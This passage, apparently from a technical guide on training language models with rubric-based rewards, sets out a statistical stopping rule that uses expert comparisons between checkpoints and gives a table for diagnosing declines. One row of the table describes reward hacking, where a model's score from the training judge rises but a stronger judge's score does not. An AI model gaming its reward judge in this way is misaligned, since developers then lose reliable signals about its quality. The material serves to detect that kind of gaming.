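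Suppose experts compare 50 pairs of old and new responses at each of six checkpoints, and training stops if they prefer the new response in 16 or fewer. If the two models are equally good, the chance of stopping is less than 1% at any one checkpoint and less than 5% over the whole run. A single check detects a decline more than 95% of the time if experts prefer the old responses 78% of the time, as model judges did after Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training, but only about one time in six if experts prefer them 60% of the time. A developer who cares about declines of that smaller size needs more pairs.

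The pattern of results also suggests where to look after a stop:

| What happens | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| The training judge's score rises, but a stronger judge's score on the same rubric doesn't | The judge |
| Both judges' scores rise, but held-out criteria or rubric-free comparisons get worse | Missing criteria, or the formula |
| The total rises, but an essential criterion falls | The weights, or a missing veto |
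| Model judges prefer the new responses, but experts prefer the old ones | Biases that the model judges share |

After stopping a run, the developer can return to the last checkpoint that passed, change the rubric and repeat the first four checks on whatever changed. The next run also needs some new monitoring prompts and held-out criteria, because the old ones become a little more like part of the training target each time the developer revises the rubric until their results look good.
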